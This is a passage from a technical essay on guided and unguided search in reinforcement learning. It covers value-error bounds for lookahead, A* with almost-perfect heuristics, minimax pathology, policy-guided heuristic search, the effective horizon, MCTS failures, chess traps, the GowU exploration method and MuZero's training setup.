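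The worst-case guarantee is often far too pessimistic. With an error of 0.01, the one-step guarantee is 1.98, which is worthless because no return on the lock is higher than 1. But one step of lookahead opens the lock every time as long as all the errors stay below 0.46, because the correct first press leads to a state worth 0.92 and a wrong one leads to a state worth 0. The size of the error matters only relative to the gap between the actions' values. An error that is the same in every state does no harm, whatever its size, because it changes all the leaf values by the same amount.

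*Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) gives a more optimistic view of lookahead. It shows that going from an estimate $\hat V$ to the actual value of the one-step lookahead policy is a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation. Close to the solution, Newton's method typically shrinks the error much faster than by a constant factor per step. In a search of $h$ steps, only the top layer does this, and the other $h-1$ layers each shrink the error by a factor of $\gamma$. In the economics survey, at $\gamma = 0.99$, repeating the backup $T$ takes 459 rounds to cut the error a hundredfold, while policy iteration, in which every round is a Newton step, typically finishes in 5 to 10. Bertsekas uses the Newton step to explain why AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess and Go, plays so much better with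 search than its trained policy plays alone. However, the fast convergence requires starting near the solution, so the value function must already be good.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the value function is exact and the bound on the loss is zero at every depth. Efroni and colleagues state that a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy under one-step lookahead with $V^*$. If the value function gives every state the same number, the search can use only the rewards within $h$ steps, and on an untouched lock it finds none until $h$ reaches ten. Search is worth the computation when the value function falls somewhere between these two cases.

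### Perfect values on the N-chain

The formula assumes that the search compares every plan, and at ten steps deep no program does. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* also states a version with an extra term for this, $\varepsilon_p$, the amount by which the plan that the search finds falls short of the best one. For an exact model and a program that carries out its whole plan, the limit is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^h}\Big[\,\frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^h\varepsilon\,\Big]$$

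As $h$ grows, the second term falls slowly, while the first tends to rise because a fixed budget covers a shrinking share of the plans.

The absorbing N-chain, the source of the ten-button lock, isolates the first term. Chang and colleagues give the program an exact model and an exact value function, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The search draws $m$ sequences of $n$ actions uniformly at random, runs them through the model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Since every reward before the last press is 0, a sequence's score comes from the value of the state where it ends, and that value is 0 if the lock has jammed. Only a sequence of $n$ correct presses scores above 0. With ten actions and 1,000 sequences, the earlier formula for random plans gives the following chance of drawing at least one such sequence.

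| Length of the sequences | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a score above 0 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 0.010 | $10^{-7}$ |

Looking further ahead therefore makes the search worse here, although its information is correct. Even 0.63 is low, because the program needs to succeed at many decisions in a row. If it presses a random button whenever all its sequences score 0, a three-step search opens the ten-press lock about 4% of the time, while a one-step search with the same values opens it every time.

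The search fails because it draws all $n$ presses before it looks at a single value. After the first press, the value function already separates the right button (0.92) from the nine wrong ones (0). About 900 of the 1,000 sequences can no longer succeed at that point, but the search keeps drawing presses for them. If it instead checked the values after every press and continued only from the best state, it would need ten evaluations per press, or 100 in all. The version that fails makes 10,000 calls to the model. The example is therefore a much better argument against sampling whole plans blindly than against searching with good values.

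A value function can rank states once the search has reached them, but it does not propose actions. The search can try every action instead, which takes $A$ evaluations per step, or 10 on the lock and about 200 in Go. When an action is a list of torques for a robot's joints, the program can't try them all, so it has to sample, and a policy gives it a distribution to sample from. If each press on the lock comes from a policy that is right half the time, 1,000 sequences of ten presses contain a fully correct one with probability 0.62. If the policy is right 90% of the time, ten sequences contain one with probability 0.99.

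Refining the samples does not replace the policy on this problem. TD-MPC2 draws new candidates near the best ones from the previous round, but when all the candidates score 0, none is better than the others. Chang and colleagues suggest that such algorithms plan only about three steps ahead partly because long plans are hard to sample and partly because of errors in the model.

### Estimates that are off by one

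Programs for puzzles and logistics problems usually use a *heuristic*, an estimate of how many steps remain to the goal. It is a value function with the sign reversed and no discounting. The best-known algorithm that uses one, A\*, always expands the state with the lowest $g + h$, where $g$ is the number of steps taken so far and $h$ now stands for the heuristic. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first solution that A\* returns is a shortest one.

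A\* can still need a large search when its heuristic is nearly perfect. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that if a heuristic's error never exceeds a constant, the number of expansions grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, found that this does not hold on the standard test problems for planning programs. They subtracted a small constant $c$ from the true distance to the goal and counted the states that A\* must still expand.

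In one of these problems, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 20 balls, the shortest plan has 59 steps and there are about 243 million states. If the heuristic is one step too low, A\* has to expand about 122 million of them. If it is three steps too low, A\* has to expand all but 42 states. In a block-stacking problem where the top block of a tower of 15 has to go to the bottom, an error of one step leads to at least 103 million expansions.

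This happens because the robot can carry the balls in any order, so nearly every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some shortest plan. When the estimates are one step too low, each of those states looks as though it might lead to a 58-step plan, and A\* must rule that out before it can stop. Pohl's proof assumed a single goal and a search space in which different paths never meet again. Planning problems routinely violate the second assumption.

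This much search is needed to prove that a plan is shortest, but finding a plan takes far less. Helmert and Röger mention that two of the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, while a planner that accepts any solution solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Their heuristic is one step too low everywhere, so it still puts the states in the right order, apart from ties right next to the goal. A robot that always moved to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate would finish in 59 steps with hardly any search. So the result limits how much good values can help programs that need the best answer, but has little bearing on programs that only need a good one. Learned heuristics, by contrast, have errors that differ from state to state and can put the states in the wrong order.

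### When looking deeper picks worse moves

The guarantee for lookahead improves with depth only because of discounting. In chess, a win in sixty moves counts as much as a win in ten, so $\gamma = 1$, and the guarantee is no reason to expect a deeper search to choose better. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games a deeper search chooses worse, an effect he called pathology.

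A small model is enough to produce it. Two players take turns, every position offers two moves, and every position is a win for one side or the other. The player to move is winning in 62% of positions, the proportion that stays the same from one level of the tree to the next, and the positions are otherwise independent. The program misjudges the winner at a leaf 10% of the time. Starting from a position where one move wins and the other loses, it searches to a fixed depth, assumes best play by both sides, and chooses at random if the two moves look equal. The first row of the table gives its chance of picking the losing move.

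| Moves looked ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions independent | 10% | 13% | 14% | 18% | 19% |
| Winner settled by the first move | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

Errors grow in the first row because a lost position looks won if the evaluation is wrong about either of the two replies. One layer of search therefore raises the error rate on lost positions from 10% to 19%. The error rate on won positions is lower, but not by enough to compensate.

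In the second row the evaluation is just as unreliable, and the only difference is that all the positions that follow a move have the same winner. Many leaves now provide evidence about the same fact, so mistakes do harm only when they coincide, and depth helps a great deal. Nau and others gave this as one reason ordinary games rarely show the effect, because neighbouring chess positions tend to be about equally good. Another explanation is that evaluations get more accurate further down. In the first model, deeper search neither helps nor hurts in the long run if the leaf errors shrink by about a fifth with each extra move. Judea Pearl argued that real games gain this accuracy from positions where the game is over or as good as over, since a search makes no mistakes about those.

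The replies explain why chess programs get stronger with depth, but they don't guarantee that deeper search will help. In 2010, Nau and colleagues found pathology in parts of real games too, including some chess endgames. MCTS is less exposed to pathology than plain minimax search because it averages the leaf values below a move instead of passing up the highest or lowest one, although it increasingly concentrates its simulations on the moves with the highest averages. In single-player problems the nearest equivalent is overestimation, which is the main problem with search in continuous control.

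### Policy-guided heuristic search

The selection rule of AlphaGo and MuZero uses a policy and a value function together, but it has no useful upper limit on the number of expansions in puzzles with one player. Orseau and Lelis designed a search that does. Policy-guided heuristic search (PHS) expands the node with the lowest cost, as Levin tree search does, but multiplies the cost by a factor $\eta$ that depends on the heuristic:

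$$\text{cost}(n) = \eta(n)\,\frac{g(n)}{\pi(n)}, \qquad \eta(n) \ge 1$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of nodes on the path to $n$, counting the root, and $\pi(n)$ is the path probability. With $\eta = 1$ everywhere, this is Levin tree search. The purpose of $\eta$ is to turn the cost of getting to $n$ into an estimate of the cost of getting to the solution below it. The number of expansions then satisfies

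$$N \;\le\; \frac{g(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}\;\cdot\;\eta^+(n^*) \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{tips}} \frac{\pi(n)}{\eta^+(n)}$$

where $\eta^+$ is $\eta$ raised wherever necessary so that the cost never falls along a path. The proof is the one for Levin tree search with the extra factor carried along. The first fraction is the old ceiling. The rest compares the factor at the solution with the factor at the tips of the search tree. If the heuristic gives the solution a factor of 1 and every tip a factor of 4, the ceiling drops to a quarter. If the heuristic has it backwards, the ceiling is four times higher. A perfect heuristic could assign an infinite factor to every node off the solution path, and the search would expand only the path.

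Orseau and Lelis also show that if a heuristic $h$ never overestimates the remaining steps, the factor $\eta = 1 + h/g$ never makes the upper bound on the search worse. But it doesn't improve the bound much either. A tip that is halfway to the solution gets a factor of 2, which halves its share of the sum. By comparison, raising the policy's probability of the right action from 0.25 to 0.5 at each step of the thirty-step puzzle improved the bound by a factor of about a billion. In this form, a heuristic can help much more only if it recognises dead ends and gives them an infinite factor.

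Their second version, PHS\*, uses the heuristic more boldly. It assumes that the policy will be about as sure of the remaining steps as it was of the steps so far, and estimates the path probability at the solution accordingly:

$$\text{cost}(n) = \frac{g(n) + h(n)}{\pi(n)^{\,1 + h(n)/g(n)}}$$

Suppose two nodes on different paths both have a probability of 0.5 per step. One is 10 steps deep with 20 to go, and the other is 25 steps deep with 5 to go. Levin tree search gives the second a cost about 80,000 times higher, purely because it is deeper. With the cautious factor, the ratio is still about 33,000. PHS\* gives both nodes the same cost, so progress towards the goal no longer counts against a node. However, the estimate can be too high, in which case only the general guarantee applies.

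In their 2021 experiments, each method started with no knowledge and learned from the puzzles it solved in seven days of computing. The table gives the number of test puzzles solved out of 1,000 and, in brackets, the average number of expansions per solved puzzle. The Witness is a puzzle in which the solver draws a path that separates coloured squares. Weighted A\* is A\* with the heuristic multiplied by 1.5, and greedy best-first search uses only the heuristic.

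| Method | Guides | Sokoban | The Witness | 24-tile puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | policy | 1,000 (2,640) | 1,000 (520) | 9 (39,006) |
| Greedy best-first | heuristic | 914 (5,040) | 290 (10,128) | 0 |
| Weighted A\* | heuristic | 1,000 (3,729) | 999 (18,345) | 1,000 (1,990) |
| PHS, cautious factor | both | 1,000 (2,130) | 1,000 (408) | 4 (58,692) |
| PHS\* | both | 1,000 (1,522) | 1,000 (782) | 1,000 (2,867) |
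| AlphaGo-style rule | both | 229 (10,021) | 1,000 (4,212) | 0 |

On the tile puzzle, the heuristic guided the search well enough that weighted A\* beat every method that had a policy. When each state has at most four moves, a search that evaluates the heuristic at every state can do without a policy. In The Witness, the remaining distance was hard to learn, so the searches with a policy did far better. PHS\* was the only method to solve every puzzle in all three domains.

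The cautious version solved four of the 1,000 tile puzzles, while PHS\* solved all of them, although both learned a policy and a heuristic in the same way. Part of the gap comes from training, because a search that solves few puzzles has few solutions to learn from. But the gap also fits the arithmetic above. When a policy spreads its probability over several moves at every step, the search effort grows exponentially with depth, and a factor of $1 + h/g$ cannot offset that. The policy in those experiments was also poor for tiles. With the better policy of 2023, Levin tree search solved all 1,000 without a heuristic.

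## What makes an environment hard for unguided search

A search can choose good actions with very inaccurate values, as long as the values rank the actions correctly. Even the average return of a few random rollouts from each leaf, which requires no learning, can therefore be good enough. That average is usually far below the leaf's optimal value, but if the best action still gets the highest average, the environment is easy to search, even if its episodes are long.

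*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) turned this idea into a measure of difficulty called the *effective horizon*.

### Greedy Over Random Policy

The exact definition uses a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). In a deterministic environment with $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, GORP fixes the actions of the episode one at a time, from first to last. It chooses action $i$ as follows.

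1. It lists all $A^k$ sequences of $k$ actions.
2. For each sequence it plays $m$ episodes. Every episode repeats the $i-1$ actions it has already fixed, then plays the sequence, then acts at random until the end.
3. It averages the $m$ returns for each sequence and fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

This takes $T$ decisions, each with $A^k m$ episodes of $T$ steps, or $T^2 A^k m$ steps in total. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of rollouts per sequence with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If no number is enough, $m_k$ is infinite. The effective horizon is

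$$H = \min_k H_k, \qquad H_k = k + \log_A m_k$$

and the cost of GORP with the best choice of $k$ and $m$ is $T^2 A^H$. The logarithm converts rollouts into steps of lookahead. With ten actions, a hundred rollouts per sequence cost as much as two more steps of exhaustive search.

GORP uses $A^H$ rollouts for each decision, so a budget of $B$ rollouts per decision is enough when $H \le \log_A B$. A budget equal to MuZero's 800 simulations allows an effective horizon of up to 6.1 in a game with three actions, 2.3 in an Atari game with all 18 joystick actions, and 1.3 in a Go position with 200 possible moves. An environment is challenging for search with random rollouts if its effective horizon exceeds what the budget allows.

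The number of rollouts depends on how far apart the actions' values are. Let $Q^k$ be the value of an action after $k-1$ rounds of the one-step backup from the previous section, starting from the random policy's values. Let $\Delta^k$ be the gap in $Q^k$ between the best action and the best of the others. If all rewards are non-negative and acting greedily on $Q^k$ is optimal, then GORP needs about

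$$m \approx \frac{Q^k\, V^*}{(\Delta^k)^2}$$

rollouts per sequence, up to a constant and a logarithm, in the state where this ratio is largest. The numerator limits the variance of a single rollout's return. The denominator is squared because halving the gap between two averages takes four times as many samples to detect.

### One lock, four reward schemes

The table applies the definition to the lock with ten buttons and a ten-press code, without discounting. Every row has the same buttons, code and jamming.

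| Rewards | Effective horizon | Presses GORP needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for opening the lock | about 10 | about $10^{12}$ |
| 1 for each correct press | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 for each correct press, all paid at the end | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 for opening the lock, 0.75 for one wrong first press | 10 | $10^{12}$ |

If the only reward is for opening the lock, a random rollout after the correct first press has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The random policy's values rank the correct button first, since every wrong button has a value of exactly 0, but GORP needs around a billion rollouts to detect any difference.

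When every correct press pays, GORP can try each button once. The correct button returns at least 1 and the others return 0.

Delaying those rewards to the end makes no difference to a rollout, which continues to the end and collects them. Earlier theory measured difficulty by how many steps a planner must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. By that measure, the delayed version is as hard as the first lock, since both require looking ahead ten steps.

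The decoy in the last row makes the random policy's values rank the wrong button first, by 0.75 to a billionth. This is worse than hiding the difference between the buttons, because more rollouts make the mistake more certain. Looking nine steps ahead raises the right button's value only to 0.1, so GORP has to list every sequence of ten presses to find the better reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any horizon and any number of actions.

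Real games mostly lie between these extremes. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the first 50 time steps, with three actions available at each, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. GORP therefore needs at most about 180 million steps, while the worst-case formula for a 50-step episode gives more than $10^{25}$. Two standard learning algorithms solved it in under 1.5 million steps, so even the limit of 10.2 is pessimistic.

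### The BRIDGE environments

To find out how common easy environments are, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They shortened the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and wrote a program that listed every state, up to tens of millions per environment, so that they could compute values exactly.

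They then ran PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, without search, for five million steps on each environment. The table sorts the 155 environments by whether PPO found an optimal policy and by whether acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal.

| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on random values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy on random values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

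In 104 of the 155 environments, a program given exact values for how well random play does after each action would need to look only one step ahead. These include 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. Most of the others need only a few rounds of backup first.

The figure of 104 makes the benchmarks look somewhat easier than they are. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the property holds in every environment whose only reward is for reaching a goal, because random play has some chance of success after any action that keeps the goal within reach and none after any other action. All 33 MiniGrid environments have only such rewards, so they pass automatically, as the ten-press lock does. Of the 122 Atari and Procgen environments, 71 have the property. The property also doesn't limit how many rollouts are needed, which probably explains some of the 24 environments where PPO failed.

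The effective horizon, which counts rollouts, predicts difficulty well. Among the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between $T^2A^H$ and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81. For DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values, it was 0.74. The results of PPO and DQN correlate with each other at 0.77, so the formula predicts each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results do. For the worst-case formula, based on $A^T$, the correlations were only 0.24 with PPO and 0.15 with DQN.

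PPO and DQN do not search with a model, but these correlations show that they struggle in largely the same environments as unguided search. The effective horizon therefore captures something about the environments themselves, so it is not circular to say that unguided search fails in hard environments.

BRIDGE has short episodes and no randomness, and later tests partly addressed these limits. On seven full-length Atari games, GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two and better than one of them in three more. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made the BRIDGE environments random by adding a 25% chance at every step that the previous action repeats. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. The paper also replaced GORP's averages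 with a neural network, since a program in a random environment cannot keep returning to the same state. The new algorithm did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both had solved, and it never succeeded where both had failed.

In many standard benchmarks, search needs no learned guide because exhaustive lookahead over one or a few steps, followed by random rollouts, finds an optimal policy. Success without a policy or value function on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that unguided search would work in Go or on long puzzles.

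### A better starting policy

GORP can finish its rollouts with any policy, and a better one shortens the effective horizon. For environments that only reward reaching a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}$$

where $p$ is a lower limit on the policy's chance of reaching the goal after any action that keeps it reachable. The policy must give every action some probability. On the ten-press lock, $p$ is the chance of getting the last nine presses right.

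| Policy for the rollouts | $p$ | Effective horizon at most | Presses at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $10^{-9}$ | 10.5 | $3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Right half the time at each press | 0.002 | 4.2 | 1.5 million |
| Right 90% of the time at each press | 0.39 | 1.9 | 7,700 |

They also tested this on 82 of the BRIDGE environments. They started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar environments, and recomputed the effective horizon using those policies instead of the random policy. The change in the effective horizon predicted how much starting from a pretrained policy changed PPO's training time. Formulas that depend only on the number of states or the length of the episode cannot predict any change, because a pretrained policy changes neither.

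An environment's difficulty therefore depends on the search used on it. The lock is nearly impossible for a search with random rollouts but easy for one whose rollouts press the right button half the time.

The measure leaves out generalisation, the ability to carry what works in one state over to similar ones, and computing it requires a full table of the environment. The formula for goals can also greatly overestimate the measure. For an empty five-by-five grid with 100-step episodes, the formula gives 8.5, while a more careful calculation gives less than 1.64, or about six rollouts per decision.

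### Rewards that lead MCTS astray

GORP gives every sequence the same number of rollouts, whereas MCTS concentrates its simulations on branches that have done well. This saves a lot of work when early returns are informative, but when they are misleading, MCTS can do far worse than trying every sequence.

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first presented in 2007) gives an example of this. A chain has $D$ steps, and at each step the program can continue or leave. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of $1-1/D$, leaving at the second gives $1-2/D$, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing to the very end gives 1. With twenty steps, the rewards for leaving are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so the rewards a search finds along the way get worse as it approaches the best one.

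Orseau and Munos corrected the original proof in 2024 and extended it to AlphaGo's selection rule. The argument starts from the simulation that first reaches the end of the chain.

1. On that simulation, "continue" had a score at least as high as "leave" at every step.
2. Until then, every simulation that continued past an exit had earned at least $1/D$ less than the exit pays. The exploration bonus for continuing must therefore have been at least $1/D$.
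3. Let $n_d$ be the number of simulations that have reached the state $d$ steps along the chain. The bonus for continuing into it is $c\sqrt{n_{d-1}}/(n_d+1)$, where $c$ is the exploration constant times the prior. For the bonus to be at least $1/D$, the state before it must have received

$$n_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{n_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

simulations.

The square does the damage. With $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, a state with 16,000 visits needs 160,000 at the state before it, then 16 million, then 160 billion, then $1.6 \times 10^{19}$. Near the end of the chain the counts are too small for this to start, but they at least double with every step back towards the root. In total, the search needs at least

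$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

simulations to find the best reward. For $D=20$ and $c=2$ this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper's own worked example states $2^{2048}$, which is more than the formula yields.) Trying all the sequences takes $2^{20}$, about a million.

UCT does worse still, because its bonus grows only with the square root of a logarithm:

$$Q(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

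Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state. Each step back along the chain now exponentiates the number of visits instead of squaring it, so the total is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the chain's length. Coquelin and Munos trace the failure to the confidence bound behind this formula. The bound assumes that the returns from a branch are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In a tree, the distribution changes as the search below the branch changes, so early returns can make a branch look reliably bad before the search reaches the best part of that branch.

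They proposed safer rules, but each has a drawback. A much larger bonus near the root removes the double exponential, but it makes the search sample both halves of a tree almost evenly for time exponential in $D$, even if one half contains only zeros and the other only ones. Treating every leaf as a separate option takes on the order of $2^D$ simulations. Their preferred algorithm discards whole branches early, but it must be given a limit in advance on how much the rewards within a branch can vary, which is a form of guidance.

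Orseau and Munos assume a uniform prior in their proof, and a good prior removes the problem. If the policy gives "continue" a probability of 0.99 and the exploration constant is 4, the value that gives $c = 2$ under the uniform prior, then under the AlphaGo rule each simulation gets one step further. The search reaches the end of a twenty-step chain after about twenty simulations. A prior that favoured leaving would make the search take even longer than a uniform prior does.

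### Jammed locks and chess traps

A wrong press jams the lock permanently, so a random episode succeeds with probability one in ten billion. If wrong presses did nothing, a program pressing at random would open the lock after 100 presses on average, since each correct press would take about ten tries. Irreversible mistakes hurt unguided search because almost all random continuations lead to states from which success is impossible.

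In two-player games, the opponent can prevent a player from recovering from a mistake. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a *level-k trap* as a position, reached by a player's own bad move, in which the opponent can force a win within $k$ moves. Traps are rare or absent in Go, where players win by accumulating territory, but common in chess, where checkmate ends the game. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions 47 half-moves in offered the player a move into a trap of level 5 or less.

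An exhaustive search to depth $k+1$ always detects a level-$k$ trap. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT with random rollouts the same number of nodes as this search and recorded its estimates on four chess positions. The estimates range from $-1$ for a certain loss to $+1$ for a certain win, so the correct value of every trap move is $-1$.

| Trap level | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
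|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In level-5 and level-7 traps, the losing move looks almost as good as the best one. More simulations did not reliably help. When UCT started inside the trap with a limit of ten times as many nodes as exhaustive search needs, it found the forced loss at level 3 but usually missed it at levels 5 and 7. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven moves deep, although the proof of the loss lay within the first seven moves.

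Averaging makes such errors slow to correct. Suppose a move has had $n$ simulations with a mean return of $v$, and the search then finds a line that always returns 1. In Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a short calculation gives the number of further simulations before the mean reaches $\tau$:

$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1 - \tau}$$

After 10,000 simulations with a mean of 0, reaching 0.7 takes another 23,000, even if every one of them wins.

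The same work also tested UCT with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess in place of rollouts. With 100 simulations, this version scored 85.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep with the same evaluation function. Without any chess knowledge, UCT was the stronger method, scoring 94% against an exhaustive search four moves deep that used a random rollout at each leaf.

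So a reasonable value function was not enough to make this kind of search good at chess, perhaps because the search also needed a good policy. In 2017, AlphaZero played chess at a superhuman level with a tree search that also averages returns, but its learned policy prior concentrated the simulations on a few plausible moves and replies. If the prior gives the winning reply a high probability, the search examines it early, before thousands of harmless lines have raised the average.

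### Search that looks for the unfamiliar

Some programs search with neither a policy nor a value function and succeed in games where most learning algorithms fail, by giving priority to states they have rarely seen. The best-known example, Go-Explore (2019, with a fuller version in 2021), groups game screens into cells, saves a game state for each cell, and repeatedly returns to a saved state to explore from there. It did well on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, two Atari games in which rewards are so far apart that random play almost never finds one.

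*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduced a tree search called Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU) that doesn't need hand-designed cells. It runs 128 copies of the game at once, in four groups of 32, and repeats the following steps.

1. Each copy picks a random action and mostly sticks to it for a short stretch, between 5 and 15 steps in Montezuma's Revenge.
2. If a copy loses a life, the program discards its state and replaces it with the state of the group's best surviving copy. The best copy is the one with the most reward so far. If several are tied, it is the one in the least familiar state.
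3. If every copy in a group has lost a life, the group goes back a few stretches and tries again.
4. After 10 to 20 stretches, all copies in a group move to the state of the best one.

Random network distillation (RND) measures how familiar a state is by training a neural network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The predictions are worse on screens unlike those the network has trained on, so a large error indicates a new state.

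The lock shows why discarding failures matters. If 128 copies each press a random button, about 13 survive, and the others restart from the survivors' state. Ten rounds, or 1,280 presses, open the lock. The chance that no copy survives a given round is about one in a million. An unguided search that doesn't remember the states it has seen needs billions of sequences to open the same lock.

The table shows scores on three Atari games. The methods in the first two rows give a learning program a bonus for reaching new states, the approach that GowU is meant to replace.

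| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND bonus (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU, paths that the search found | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| GowU, policy trained on those paths | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

GowU found these paths even though the games sometimes repeated the previous action at random, whereas Go-Explore explored a deterministic version. GowU also solved simulated robot tasks in which every action is a list of continuous numbers, such as opening a door with a 24-joint hand.

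The search needs the uncertainty signal. When Mhammedi and Cohan instead picked a surviving copy at random as the best one, the search did not complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. They also built some hand-written knowledge into the program. It treated losing a life as a failure in all three games, and in Pitfall! it treated any negative reward as a failure too. In the robot-hand tasks, they added a reward for first touching the object. The method also needs a simulator that can return to any saved state.

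Because GowU ranks copies by reward first and novelty second, decoy rewards can still trap it. Mhammedi and Cohan found one in Montezuma's Revenge, where a bug lets the player lose a key in one room and collect a reward for it. The key later reappears, so the player can repeat this forever. The researchers had to mark this event as a failure by hand to keep the search from staying on the same level.

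### Whether uncertainty counts as guidance

GowU takes random actions and does not estimate future reward, yet it reached scores that no earlier method had reached without game-specific knowledge. The statement by Hamrick and colleagues that search is ineffective without a strong value function or policy is therefore false for GowU if read literally.

However, the two results concern different uses of search. Hamrick and colleagues studied programs that search before every action, with at most 150 simulations. GowU searched once for good paths through Montezuma's Revenge, using 400 million frames, or about 100 million actions. A separate learning algorithm then trained a policy on these paths for 15 to 20 billion frames, and that policy plays without search. GowU is evidence that a long search can discover good behaviour without a policy or value function, but it doesn't show whether a short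 search can choose a good move without them.

The uncertainty estimate also partly serves as a value function, since its scores determine which states the search extends. The experiment with random selection suggests that the search fails without some such score. It therefore makes sense to widen "guidance" to include any signal that ranks unfinished paths, whether it estimates reward, novelty or the risk of a dead end. This makes the claim that search needs guidance easier to defend but less informative, because any search that does better than random sampling must rank paths somehow.

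A program can solve a small environment without a policy or value function by seeking out actions it has not tried, but a large environment can make one necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues show that R-MAX, an algorithm that explores this way, needs at most $S \times A \times T$ steps to solve a deterministic environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode. The lock has twelve states, so the limit is 1,200 presses. Go has $10^{170}$ states, so the method helps only if the program can generalize to most positions from the ones it has seen.

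If every sequence of actions leads to a different state and only one sequence is rewarded, all unexplored states are equally new, so novelty can't guide the search. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that on such trees every learning algorithm needs about $T A^T/2$ steps in the worst case. With $A = 10$ actions and episodes of $T = 10$ steps, that is 50 billion. A policy can do better on a particular tree only if it has information from elsewhere, as the Sokoban policy did from its training on other levels.

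## The MuZero experiments

Hamrick and colleagues studied programs that run a small search before every move. In most of their 2020 experiments, they measured what search contributes while MuZero is learning. They base their claim about guidance on a smaller set of tests, in which they changed the search or the model in programs that had finished training.

### What MuZero learns

MuZero starts without the rules of the game. It learns three functions, all neural networks, and trains them together.

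- The encoder turns recent observations, such as the last four screens of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value.

The encoder and the dynamics function serve as the model in the tree search.

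During training the program plays episodes and stores them. For a stored moment $t$, it encodes the real observation, runs the dynamics function through the five actions it took next, and corrects its predictions at each step. The target for the reward is the reward that the program received. The target for the policy is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action. The target for the value is the sum of the next $n$ rewards plus a value from a later search:

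$$z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n v^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+n}$$

Here $v^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+n}$ is the mean return of all simulations the program ran $n$ steps later. In the video games and Sokoban, $n$ is 10.

MuZero's hidden states only have to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies, so the model never has to predict what the next screen looks like. Hamrick and colleagues retrained MuZero on five tasks with an extra penalty for failing to reconstruct the observation. Learning started sooner in four of the five, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

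### Eight tasks

Two of the tasks are Atari games, Ms. Pacman and Hero. Minipacman is a toy version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes and ghosts that move partly at random. Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle from the Levin tree search experiments. 9x9 Go is played on a board with 81 points instead of 361, and the opponent was Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level with 10,000 simulations per move.

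The other three tasks are simulated robots. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright and gets a reward only when it succeeds. In Cheetah it has to run, and in Humanoid it has to stand up. MuZero needs a finite list of actions, so the researchers divided the range of each joint into five settings.

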